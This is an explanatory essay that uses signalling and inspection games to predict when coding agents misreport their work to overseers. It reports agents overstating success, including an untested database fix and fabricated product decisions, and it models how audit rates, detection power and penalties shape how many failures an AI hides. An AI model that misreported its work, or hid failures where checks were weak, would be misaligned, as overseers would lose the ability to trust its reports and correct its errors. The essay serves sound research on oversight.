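# When a mostly reliable AI would misreport: predictions from models of mixed honest and deceptive signalling

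## How a signalling game describes an AI's report to its overseer

A signalling game models communication between two parties who may want different things. One party observes a fact and sends a signal about it; the other sees only the signal and must act on it. Economists use these games to study honesty in advertising, and biologists use them to study courtship displays and the begging of young animals. Signalling in some of these games is partly honest, meaning that most signals are true, some are false, and receivers still respond to them. People who oversee AI systems are now in the receiver's position. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, works through a long task and returns a summary. Its overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept the work, may know little about it beyond that summary. If such summaries are mostly true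 but sometimes false, models of partly honest signalling might predict when the false ones occur.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A user complained that a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to set up the tables and reported that the change ensured they would exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its set-up routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

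### The parts of the game

In this case the agent is the sender and the user, as overseer, is the receiver. The state is whether the fix works. Game theorists would treat a failed fix as a weak state, meaning one that a sender would rather hide. The signal is the agent's report, which is favourable or unfavourable. The overseer then either accepts the work or spends attention or computing time checking it. The audit rate is the probability that the overseer checks a given favourable report, and the detection power is the probability that checking a false report exposes it. Restarting the server had high detection power against missing tables. A glance at the edited code would have had much less, because the new calls were visible there.

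Payoffs rank the outcomes for each party. The overseer gains from accepting sound work and loses from accepting broken work, and any check reduces its payoff. The agent's payoff is harder to define because it is not obvious that a program wants anything, but the models do not require it to. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) traces the framework to the philosopher David Lewis, who assumed that sender and receiver choose their rules rationally, and to Brian Skyrms, who replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning. In Skyrms's version, a payoff is whatever makes a behaviour more common in later rounds.

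The nearest equivalent for a language model is reward during training. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that credits stated success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output, and its scores from an automated judge rose without any gain in accuracy. An agent may therefore act as if it benefits from having its report accepted, even in a session where it gains nothing, because the rewards that shaped its habits came during training.

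A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither could do better by changing only its own rule. A rule may be mixed, meaning that it selects among different behaviours with fixed probabilities in the same situation. Three kinds of equilibrium matter in the database case.

| Equilibrium | Agent whose fix works | Agent whose fix has failed | Overseer who receives a favourable report |
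|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Reports success | Admits failure | Accepts |
| Pooling | Reports success | Reports success | Always accepts or always checks, depending on how often such work succeeds |
| Hybrid | Reports success | Reports success some of the time | Accepts some of the time, checks the rest |

In a separating equilibrium, the report is fully reliable and the overseer has no reason to check it. But an overseer who never checks never catches a misreport, so the equilibrium lasts only if the AI has a lying cost that outweighs what it would gain by misreporting. A lying cost is a loss that the sender bears from misreporting whether or not anyone finds out. In a pooling equilibrium, the AI reports "done" after every task, whether or not it completed the task, so the report carries no information.

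A hybrid equilibrium falls between these. Shea and colleagues give an example from courtship, in which males of high or low quality can send a showy signal that burdens the low-quality ones twice as much. High-quality males always send it, low-quality males send it one time in three, and females accept half of the males that send it. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, because each side's mix leaves the other indifferent between its options. Half of the showy signals come from low-quality males. These proportions imply that only one male in four is of high quality, so the signal is still informative because it raises the probability of high quality to one in two.

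An overseer can also check the work, which can reveal its state, while the females in this model can only accept or refuse a male, and refusing reveals nothing about him. A hybrid equilibrium can exist without being the outcome to expect. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a game in which a child signals its need to a parent. Hybrid equilibria appear when signalling reduces the child's fitness too little to sustain complete honesty, but pooling equilibria exist alongside them.

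### When a false report counts as deception

Lying ordinarily implies an intention to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) makes this point and borrows a solution from researchers who study animal behaviour. They face the same difficulty with animals, so they define deception functionally, by what a signal does.

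The fullest version for AI comes from a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception*, which builds on the theory of animal signals. A signal is deceptive, on their definition, under three conditions:

- the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- that action is a rational response to what the receiver now believes;
- that belief departs from the sender's own belief.

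The database report meets the first condition if training rewarded acceptance of the agent's work. It easily meets the second, since a user who believes that the tables exist has good reason to accept the work. It is harder to say whether the report meets the third, because nothing in Yang and colleagues' account shows that the agent had any sign, when it wrote its report, that the routine was discarding commands. It is also unclear what "belief" means for a language model.

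Researchers who measure false reports avoid this problem by comparing reports with records instead of beliefs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file that it never opened. This definition requires no inference about intent, and it differs from the usual test for hallucination, which compares a statement with the input or with knowledge of the world.

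From here on, a misreport is a report that differs from what the AI's own information supports. An agent that reports a pass because a faulty test log showed one has made an honest mistake. The database report is a mild misreport because the agent's information supported only "I have added the calls and have not tested them", and the agent claimed more.

A case at the other end of the scale comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent asked a user sixteen planning questions through a broken tool, received sixteen empty answers, and then committed a file of specific product decisions that the user had never made. The analysis treats a false claim as an error if the agent had some basis for it, such as a misread log, and as a fabrication if it had none, as with these empty answers.

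The measured rate of misreporting depends heavily on what is counted. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports from SWE-chat. In the same collection, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. These figures are compatible because the first covers any unfaithful claim in a report, while the second covers only flagrant or consequential cases in a session. Neither is a rate of deception in the functional sense, since neither shows that the AI makes false claims because they benefit it.

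Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs that distinguish strategy from error. A strategic signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar contexts, and it changes what the receiver does. The first sign matters most here. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues added four to-do files to an existing six and reported fourteen pending items, an error that benefits nobody. But of the 339 unfaithful claims that they classified, 69.3% overstated the success of the task, and random error would not obviously lean so far in one direction. However, the sample is also skewed, because it began with claims that users had challenged, and users have more reason to challenge a false "done" than a wrong count.

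Silence is harder to classify, and the definitions differ on it. Shea and colleagues reserve deception for signals with false content, so a sender who stays vague about which of two states holds is only withholding information. The survey's functional account also covers strategic silence. The choice of definition affects how omissions in real reports are classified. When twelve models reviewed collections of files in a study by Smyth and colleagues, 52.8% of the incomplete reviews explicitly claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. These omissions look close to misreports, because the prompts had asked the agents to report how they scoped the review.

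Shea and colleagues count a false signal as deception only if the receiver falls for it; otherwise, the sender has only attempted to deceive. An overseer who checks more often will therefore be deceived less often, even if the agent misreports as often as before. Predictions about an agent's conduct have to concern all its misreports, including those the overseer catches.

### From honest signals to signals honest on average

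Biologists came to mixed honesty by asking, as Kane and Zollman put it, why honesty exists at all where a signaller stands to gain from deceit. The standard answer was the handicap principle, proposed by Amotz Zahavi in 1975, which holds that signals are reliable because they handicap the signaller, as a peacock's train does. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) modelled the idea mathematically. It proved, under fairly general conditions, that a stable signalling equilibrium exists if the principle's conditions hold, and that any signalling equilibrium satisfies those conditions. The principle became the textbook explanation, and biologists came to believe that stable signals must be honest.

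In 1993, Johnstone and Grafen argued in *Animal Behaviour* that stable signals need only be honest on average. They showed formally that the handicap principle cannot entirely rule out dishonesty if signallers use several different strategies at equilibrium, and concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. A receiver who cannot tell one kind of sender from another can respond only to what a signal indicates on average across all of them, so some senders can exaggerate.

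In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) reject the handicap principle outright and hold that signals can persist without being honest even on average. On their account, honesty depends on the cost of cheating, not on the cost of the honest signal. This account fits AI reports much better than the example of the peacock's train does. A false claim of success takes no more effort to produce than a true one, so if anything keeps an agent's reports honest, it has to be a penalty on misreporting, through checks or through a lying cost that training has instilled.

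### Three predictions and a question about tolerance

If partial honesty carries over to AI, misreports should be more common when detection is unlikely, either because audits are rare or because checks often miss them. They should also be more common when the stakes are high, because a favourable report then gains the agent more. They should be concentrated in the weak state, when the work has failed or the agent lacks the ability the task demands.

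These predictions are all less simple than they sound. High stakes can mean a large gain for the agent or a large loss for the overseer, and a large potential loss gives the overseer more reason to check, which discourages misreporting. The prediction about weak states looks true by definition in a game with two states, since only an agent in the weak state can send a false favourable signal. It is more informative in real work, where an agent can succeed at a task and still give a false account of it, as happened with the miscounted to-do files.

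Checking every report may burden an overseer more than an occasional false report does, in which case a sensible overseer might let a few false reports through. Under that policy, the share of false reports could hold steady or grow over time.

On one view, misreports and checks settle into a stable mix, in which some false reports persist but overseers still benefit from relying on the reports. On a second, misreporting escalates because each unpunished false report strengthens the tendency to send another. On a third, misreports result from training artefacts and limited ability rather than strategy. Chen and colleagues complain that game-theoretic accounts of deception tend to overlook this kind of explanation.

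## The case that honest and false signals can settle into a stable mix

The case for a stable mix comes mainly from models of animal signalling. In these models, dishonesty persists even though no animal makes a mistake. Lying benefits the signaller less as it becomes more common, until it is no better than honesty. At that frequency, enough signals are still true that receivers would gain nothing by ignoring them all.

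The clearest example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Kane and Zollman studied as a game between child and parent. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised it to illustrate the handicap principle and named it after a dying soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man.

### A child that begs and a parent that may refuse

The child is needy with probability *p* and otherwise healthy, and only the child knows which. It can stay silent or send a signal, which reduces its fitness by *c*. The parent decides whether to give the child a resource such as food. Before any reduction for signalling, a child that receives the resource has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy child has a fitness of 1 − *a* and a healthy child 1 − *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the resource and 1 − *d* if it gives it away. Because they are related,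 each also benefits from the other's success, and the relatedness *k* measures how much.

Giving costs the parent *d* and returns *k* times whatever the child gains. The child, in turn, bears a share *kd* of the parent's loss, so a healthy child still wants the resource if *b* is greater than *kd*. A hybrid equilibrium exists under three conditions:

- the parent would want to give to a needy child but not to a healthy one (*a* ≥ *d*/*k* ≥ *b*);
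- the signal is too cheap to deter a healthy child from begging (*b* > *c* + *kd*);
- a parent that knew nothing about its child's state would keep the resource (*d* > *k*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)).

Under these conditions, no fixed pair of rules in which the signal carries information can last. Suppose only needy children signal. The parent then does best to answer every signal, so healthy children can gain by signalling too. If all children signal, the signal carries no information and the parent does best never to give food. A signal that never brings food is a waste, so healthy children should stop sending it. Once they stop, signals are reliable again and the parent should go back to answering them.

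Kane and Zollman compare this cycle to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable loses, so both players have to randomise. In the begging game, the child mixes "signal only when needy" with "always signal", and the parent mixes "give when there is a signal" with "never give". The game also has a pooling equilibrium in which parents never give, so even needy children have no reason to beg.

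As in the courtship example, the frequencies are those that leave both sides indifferent between their options. If a share *x* of signals is honest, the parent is indifferent when *k*(*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*) = *d*, which gives *x* = (*d* − *kb*) / (*k*(*a* − *b*)). If the parent answers a share *q* of signals, a healthy child is indifferent when *q*(*b* − *kd*) = *c*, so *q* = *c* / (*b* − *kd*).

With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.03, *d* = 0.42, *k* = 0.5 and a quarter of children needy, all needy children signal, healthy children signal 1 time in 27, and parents respond to 1 signal in 3. In a group of 108 children, all 27 needy children and 3 of the 81 healthy ones signal, so 90% of the signals are honest. Parents answer 10 of the 30 signals, on average 9 from needy children and 1 from a healthy child. The other 18 needy children signal honestly and get nothing, so honest signallers bear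 most of the harm from the parents' caution.

Other values give a much less honest mix. If the parent loses 0.27 instead of 0.42 by giving, half of the healthy children signal and only 40% of signals are honest. A parent that loses less by giving can tolerate more false signals before refusing becomes the better choice. Whatever the values, the signal still carries some information.

A parent that is indifferent between answering signals and ignoring them gains nothing on average from this information, because it would do just as well by ignoring every signal. The needy children get the benefit, so the mix can be stable without being good for both sides.

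### How easily evolution finds the mix

The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Quanta Magazine (2013) that proofs that costly signals can keep communication honest don't show whether evolution ever produces such signals. In 1997, he and his colleagues found that complete honesty can require signals so costly that both sides would be better off if the signals had never evolved. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argues that partial honesty is at least as plausible and avoids large signal costs. According to Quanta Magazine, a simulated population can reach this partially honest equilibrium.

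Kane and Zollman tested this more widely using the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which a rule spreads if it does better than average in its population. They generated 1,000 games with random payoffs that allow complete honesty through costly signals, and ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of these games, hardly any starting population reached honest signalling. In a matching sample of games with less costly signals, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often.

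The two samples involve different games, so Kane and Zollman built a single game in which the child can choose between a signal that lowers its own payoff a lot and one that lowers it only a little. Signalling can be completely honest with the first signal or partially honest with the second. For the vast majority of payoff values, partial honesty was more likely.

These results come from simulations of large populations without mutation or chance events, and Kane and Zollman leave open whether the equilibrium would still matter if chance played a role. Mutation seems to help the equilibrium, judging by a similar game that Huttegger and Zollman studied. Such mixes also appear outside families. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers use schooling to signal their ability to employers. He found that complete honesty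 is unlikely to emerge there either, and that partly informative mixtures are important. Whether a population settles at such a mixture or keeps circling it is a separate question.

The hybrid equilibrium becomes implausible, however, when signalling barely lowers the sender's payoff. If *c* in the worked example falls from 0.03 to 0.003, 90% of signals are still honest, but the parent answers only 1 in 30. That outcome is hard to distinguish from one in which parents ignore signals altogether, and Kane and Zollman's simulated populations seldom reached it. This makes it hard to apply the begging game directly to AI reports, which take almost no effort to send. A closer model would have signals that don't lower the sender's payoff and a receiver whose response can hurt a liar.

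### Bluffing when signals are free

The biologist Magnus Enquist published such a model in 1985. Two animals compete for something they cannot share. Each is weak or strong and knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Each first shows signal A or B, and showing either does not in itself leave it worse off. It then flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if its opponent does not withdraw.

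In the honest version, strong animals show A and weak ones show B. A weak animal gives way to an opponent that shows A and fights one that shows B. A strong animal attacks an opponent that shows A but lets one that shows B retreat. A bluffer, a weak animal that shows A, scares off honest weak rivals but also provokes strong ones. Enquist showed that honesty is stable if a bluffer cannot escape a strong animal's attack and the resulting fight harms it enough. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) also found that signals of fighting ability can be stable even when they take nothing to produce.

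In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) builds on his earlier finding that honest animals and bluffers can coexist in Enquist's game. To illustrate how with invented numbers, suppose half of the animals are weak, the prize is worth 10, two weak animals each lose 4 if they fight, and a weak animal loses 8 if a strong one attacks it. When two bluffers meet, both back down, and each gets the prize half the time.

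| Share of weak animals that bluff | Average payoff from bluffing | Average payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All | −1.5 | 0 |

Weak animals do better by bluffing while bluffing is rare, because most weak opponents are honest and give way. As bluffing spreads, bluffers meet fewer opponents they can scare but just as many strong ones. Bluffing and honesty do equally well when a quarter of the weak animals bluff, at which point one show of strength in five is false. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of each type depends on how common the types are. The mix also depends on how severe the punishment is. If a strong animal's attack reduced a weak one's payoff by more than 9, even the first bluffer would do worse than if it were honest. If the attack reduced it by less than 5, every weak animal would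 bluff.

Számadó describes two ways a population could produce such a mix. A fixed share of weak animals might always bluff while the rest never do, or every weak animal might bluff some of the time. The overall rate of false signals is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which case applies is to observe the same individuals repeatedly. The same would be true of AI, where a misreporting rate of 10% could come from one model in ten that always misreports or from ten models that each misreport 10% of the time.

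Research on birdsong offers some support for fixed differences between individuals. In several species, a quiet call known as soft song takes almost no effort to produce, predicts that the singer will attack, and seems to stay reliable because listeners retaliate. Yet Akçay and colleagues found that some birds consistently signal more than their aggressiveness warrants, and others consistently less. Számadó argues that frequency-dependent selection could explain both habits, though Akçay and colleagues did not list it among their possible explanations.

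### The dispute over whether bluffing evolves

In 2009, Szalai and Számadó simulated Enquist's game with eight possible strategies and more than 10,000 combinations of payoffs, and found a wide range of honest and partly dishonest outcomes. Two groups of critics dispute that mixed cheating would evolve in the game. When Hamblin and Hurd started from random or nearly random behaviour, no signalling of any kind evolved. Helgesen and colleagues objected that Szalai and Számadó had left out most of the possible strategies and had altered the payoffs. They tried all 324 strategies with 12 combinations of payoffs, found no mixed cheating, and concluded that there was "no working game theoretical model" of it.

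In 2017, Számadó used simulations to try to find out which assumptions caused the disagreement. He allowed every strategy to evolve, although only 36 of them differ in behaviour when each animal is weak or strong for life. He also varied the payoffs, the range of values for the prize and the costs, and whether the population began with random strategies or the original eight.

The starting population made a large difference. Most populations that started at random ended up with no signalling, whichever payoffs he used. When populations started from the original eight strategies, honest signalling was among the most frequent outcomes and mixed cheating evolved more readily. The range of values mattered about as much. Signalling was rare in the range that Helgesen and colleagues had chosen, under every combination of the other assumptions. The larger set of strategies had little effect by itself.

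The critics were partly right about the payoffs. In the 2009 version, two weak animals that both flee are still penalised as if they had fought, so bluffing does worse as bluffers become common. Számadó confirmed that this version favours mixed cheating. Switching to the payoffs that Helgesen and colleagues preferred reduced mixed cheating from almost universal to almost absent in one range of values, but did not eliminate it everywhere.

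Számadó also found that the changes that suppress bluffing suppress honest signalling too. The critics' results are therefore evidence against any signalling evolving from random behaviour, and only incidentally against a mix of honest and deceptive signals. He argues that we shouldn't expect signals to evolve from random behaviour, because they probably evolve from cues that already carry information, such as the first movements of an attack. Language models don't start from random behaviour either, since they learn to write reports from human text in which words already have meanings.

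Számadó's results show that mixed cheating can survive a larger set of strategies and different payoffs, but they cannot show how common it would be across all the contests animals might face. He took most of his payoffs from regions where signalling had evolved in the earlier study, and he was testing a model he had helped to create.

### When several listeners hear the same signal

The models so far have one listener for each signal, but real signals often reach several. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) models a sender whose listeners have different interests. The sender may gain from not being fully honest because it wants a different response from each listener, for example to attract a mate while driving off a competitor. In the model, considerable deception can persist without listeners losing all belief in the signal. Senders and listeners adjust their behaviour to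 its current payoffs, and the equations can describe this adjustment as individual learning or as evolution over generations.

The New York Times (2006) illustrated the idea with green frogs. A male's mating call attracts females, but also rival males who try to intercept them. A male that always courted whoever approached would lose mates to these rivals. If he sometimes attacks instead, he drives rivals away, although he occasionally attacks a female. Females are still better off trusting the call than ignoring it. Some small males also bluff with a different call, the croak, by lowering their voices to sound bigger. A deep croak normally indicates a large frog, so a challenger who ignored deep croaks would risk fighting a frog that really was large.

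In the two-listener model, deception can persist because a signal reaches two listeners that want different things from it. In the begging game, by contrast, a healthy child lies only to get a resource from its parent. The two-listener explanation could apply to AI reports, which may go to both a user and an automated grader with different criteria. Reeve, one of the model's creators, warned in The New York Times that it still needed detailed experimental tests.

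### Bluffing in the wild

Mantis shrimps are among the best-documented bluffers. These crustaceans live in burrows and can kill or injure each other with their front limbs. A resident threatens an intruder by raising its body and spreading these limbs, and smaller intruders usually back down. But a mantis shrimp must shed its shell to grow, and while the new shell is still soft, the animal is unable to fight. It may still make the threat. According to the University of Rochester, the biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations in one species, *Gonodactylus bredini*. He and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons then showed mathematically that bluffing can occur in a stable system of communication.

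*Stomatopod Biology* reports that newly moulted mantis shrimps threatened mostly intruders of their own size or smaller, and commonly abandoned the burrow when the intruder was much larger. This suggests that they bluff where a bluff is likely to work. It also reports that animals of intermediate strength tend not to threaten at all, because of the risks. Dividing the animals simply into weak and strong cannot capture this pattern, in which the false signals come from the animals in the worst condition.

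Male fiddler crabs have one greatly enlarged claw, which they wave at females and use against rivals. A male that loses this claw can grow another, which may look impressive but be a poorer weapon. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* helps to explain why a claw's appearance may not match its strength. A claw works best as a visual signal when it is large and light, but as a weapon when it is short and heavy, and species whose claws are large for their weight tend to have a weaker grip. Because this comparison is between species, it shows a conflict between the claw's two functions but does not measure how often individual crabs bluff.

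Field cases like these show that false signals persist within a species and that rivals often heed them, but not that a hybrid equilibrium is the cause. A newly moulted shrimp might threaten out of habit, for instance, and its opponents might be unable to tell a soft shell from a hard one. Kane and Zollman acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that hybrid equilibria exist in nature, and they add that such an equilibrium could easily look like an honest system with some random error. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to look for variation both in how senders signal and in how readily receivers respond.

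A newer paper, *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, describes a model in which both kinds of signal evolve to exaggerated sizes under a wide range of conditions, and honest signals grow larger because they also serve as weapons. But the model treats honest and dishonest signals as separate scenarios, so it also leaves open whether they can coexist.

### A laboratory test with people

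Experimenters can set the payoffs for human players, which they cannot easily do for wild animals. In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), Rubin, Bruner and colleagues had people play a signalling game in which the cost of signalling was too low to align the interests of sender and receiver. Theory predicts that signals in such a game will be partly informative, and the players did learn to communicate. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reports that partial communication can occur even when interests differ.

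This experiment is the most direct support for the theory in people, but it does not isolate the mechanism. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, note that it compared its conflict condition only with one where the players' interests were aligned. The experiment therefore could not show whether partial honesty arose because signals had a cost or because lying was a worse trade-off for some senders than for others.

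Their own experiment separated these explanations. They had 196 students play a game in which senders of high or low quality tried to obtain a resource from receivers who wanted to give it only to high-quality senders. In some conditions, the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 Hungarian forints more than the weaker one, while the resource was worth only 1,200, so they lost money even if they lied successfully. High-quality senders paid 200 more for the stronger signal. The difference between the two groups' costs did much more to keep signals reliable than the price that honest senders paid, and honesty remained very high even when the experimenters paid high-quality senders to use the stronger signal.

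## What a stable mix predicts about checks, stakes and hidden failures

Unlike the parent in the begging game, the overseer of an AI can spend resources to check whether a signal is true. Adding this option produces a small game with exact predictions about when misreports occur. These predictions depend heavily on whether the overseer decides report by report if a check is worthwhile, or fixes an audit rate in advance and keeps to it.

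### The reporting game

The AI knows whether its work is sound, but the overseer sees only its report. After a failure, the AI can either admit it or misreport success. For now, suppose that a check always exposes a misreport in time to prevent harm.

Five quantities describe the game. The values below are illustrative, not measurements of any real system, and the letters mean different things here than in the begging game.

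| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Probability that the work is sound | 0.9 |
| *k* | Overseer's cost for one check | 1 |
| *L* | Overseer's loss from accepting flawed work | 50 |
| *G* | AI's gain from a misreport that the overseer accepts | 1 |
| *P* | AI's loss from a misreport that a check exposes | 4 |

Admitting a failure is worth 0 to the AI.

As in the begging game, no pair of fixed rules is stable. If the AI admitted every failure, the overseer would stop checking, and the AI could hide every failure safely. If it did, one favourable report in ten would be false, and checks would be worthwhile again. Both sides therefore have to randomise, each in a way that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

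Suppose the overseer checks a share *a* of favourable reports. A misreport gains the AI *G* with probability 1 − *a* and loses it *P* with probability *a*, so its average payoff is (1 − *a*)*G* − *aP*. This equals 0, the payoff from admitting the failure, when *a* = *G*/(*G* + *P*). With the values above, the overseer checks 20% of favourable reports.

The share of favourable reports that are false must leave the overseer indifferent between accepting a report and checking it. If that share is *f*, the overseer loses *fL* on average by accepting a report and *k* by checking it. These losses are equal when *f* = *k*/*L*, which is 2%.

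The last unknown is *h*, the share of failures that the AI hides. On average, each task yields *s* favourable reports from sound work and (1 − *s*)*h* from hidden failures, so the share of favourable reports that are false is *f* = (1 − *s*)*h* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*). Setting *f* equal to *k*/*L* gives *h* = *sk* / ((1 − *s*)(*L* − *k*)), or about 18%.

In 1,000 tasks, 900 succeed and 100 fail. The AI admits about 82 of the failures and hides about 18, so the overseer receives about 918 favourable reports. It checks 184 of them, exposes fewer than 4 misreports and accepts nearly 15. Its checks and its losses from flawed work are together equivalent to about 918 checks, the same total as if it checked every favourable report, so the overseer, like the parent in the begging game, gains nothing from being selective.

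Game theorists call this structure the inspection game, in which a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an inspector decides whether to inspect. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version. The citizen gains *g* from a crime but receives a penalty *p* if the inspector inspects. An inspection costs the inspector *k* and earns a reward *r* if it finds a crime. In equilibrium, the crime rate is *k*/*r* and the inspection rate is *g*/*p*. Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs, as do the audit rate and the false share in the reporting game. But a citizen can always commit a crime, whereas an AI can falsely claim success only after a failure, so the AI's reliability matters too.

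Changing one value at a time shows which rates respond.

| Change | Audit rate | False share of favourable reports | Share of failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| A check costs 2 | 20% | 4% | 38% |
| A check exposes one misreport in four | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| An accepted flaw costs 500 | 20% | 0.2% | 2% |
| An accepted misreport gains the AI 4 | 50% | 2% | 18% |
| An exposed misreport costs the AI 19 | 5% | 2% | 18% |
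| 95% of the work is sound | 20% | 2% | 39% |

### Rare checks and weak checks

The stable mix does not predict more misreports where audits are rarer, because the audit rate is itself an outcome of the game. If the AI loses 19 instead of 4 when a misreport is exposed, the overseer checks only one favourable report in twenty, yet misreports are no more common than before.

Detection power has a clearer effect. *Inspection and crime prevention*, a 2013 paper on the evolution of compliance, includes a probability λ that an inspection catches an offender, which plays the same role as detection power, *q*, in the reporting game. A check prevents a loss of *L* only with probability *q*, so the overseer is indifferent when the false share is *k*/(*qL*). The AI's chance of exposure is *aq* instead of *a*, so the audit rate has to rise to *G*/(*q*(*G* + *P*)). If checks expose only a quarter of misreports,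 the false share rises from 2% to 8% and the audit rate from 20% to 80%.

In this case, misreports are most common where the overseer checks most often, because weak checks cause both. Someone who compared audit rates with misreporting rates across many kinds of task might wrongly conclude that checks don't deter misreporting.

With these values, the mix is no longer stable if detection power falls below 20%. Checking a report would then not be worthwhile, even if the AI hid every failure. Checking every report would not deter the AI either, because more than 80% of misreports would still succeed.

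A weak check can still be useful if *k* is small enough, since the false share depends on the ratio of *k* to *q*. A glance at the edited code that has *k* = 0.2 and exposes a quarter of misreports leaves a false share of 1.6%, slightly lower than a perfect check with *k* = 1 would leave. But the overseer would have to glance at four reports in five.

### Two kinds of high stakes

If the overseer loses 500 instead of 50 from an accepted flaw, it will tolerate only one false report in 500, and the AI hides fewer than 2% of its failures. If the AI gains 4 instead of 1 from an accepted misreport, it has more reason to misreport, but the overseer checks half of all favourable reports instead of a fifth, and the false share stays at 2%. In a stable mix, therefore, higher stakes never make misreports more common, and they make them rarer if the overseer has more to lose.

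The result is different if the audit rate is fixed. Suppose the overseer checks 30% of favourable reports on every task. When an accepted misreport gains the AI 1, hiding a failure is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the AI admits its failures. When the gain is 4, hiding a failure is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, so the AI hides all of them. The AI starts hiding failures once the gain exceeds about 1.7. The overseer's potential loss has no effect because the audit rate doesn't depend on it.

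A uniform audit rate is especially risky if the tasks that reward the AI most for success are also those where a hidden flaw does the most damage, because misreports would then be concentrated on those tasks. The usual prediction about high stakes therefore holds when the overseer checks all tasks equally, but not when the overseer adjusts checks to each task's risk. Experiments that assign a model a fixed audit rate test only the case of equal checks.

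### Which failures stay hidden

Only failures can produce misreports in this game, so the prediction about weak states is informative only if it is about the share of failures that the AI hides. That share rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

| Share of work that is sound | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures hidden per 1,000 tasks | Share of failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
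| 80% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 39% |
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The overseer tolerates false reports up to 2% of all favourable ones, whatever the AI's reliability. A more reliable AI sends more favourable reports, so the overseer tolerates slightly more false ones, and the AI has far fewer failures to hide. At 98% reliability, it can hide every failure without exceeding the 2% limit.

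Beyond that point, the hybrid equilibrium becomes a pooling equilibrium in which the overseer always accepts. If 99% of the work is sound, only 1% of favourable reports are false. This is better for the overseer than the earlier 2%, but the AI never reports a failure.

The same reasoning applies across tasks if the overseer can tell easy ones from hard ones. The AI would admit 98% of its failures on hard tasks, where half of the work fails, and hide all of them on easy tasks, where it almost never fails. This is unusual, since one might expect false claims of success to be more common on harder tasks. The prediction can therefore be used to distinguish the stable mix from simpler explanations, if a study gives the share of failures that were misreported and not only the share of tasks.

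The prediction depends on the overseer knowing how reliable the AI is and auditing a more reliable AI less often. If the audit rate is fixed, reliability does not affect the share of failures the AI hides, because its incentive to hide a failure is the same however rarely it fails.

### Why a higher penalty can reduce checking instead of misreporting

An obvious remedy for misreports is to penalise them more heavily, for example by subtracting more reward in training when a check exposes one. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument for such penalties in 1968. As Rauhut and Junker (2009) summarise it in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the probability of detection, so harsher punishment should reduce crime.

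Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this reasoning commits what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as given, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain, because the police respond to how much people speed.

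Tsebelis proved that, in the equilibrium of the game between drivers and police, a larger penalty doesn't change how often drivers speed but makes police enforce the limit less often. He accepted that drivers would speed less often at first. But the police would then patrol less, and drivers would speed more often until they were again indifferent between speeding and obeying the limit, and the police between patrolling and not.

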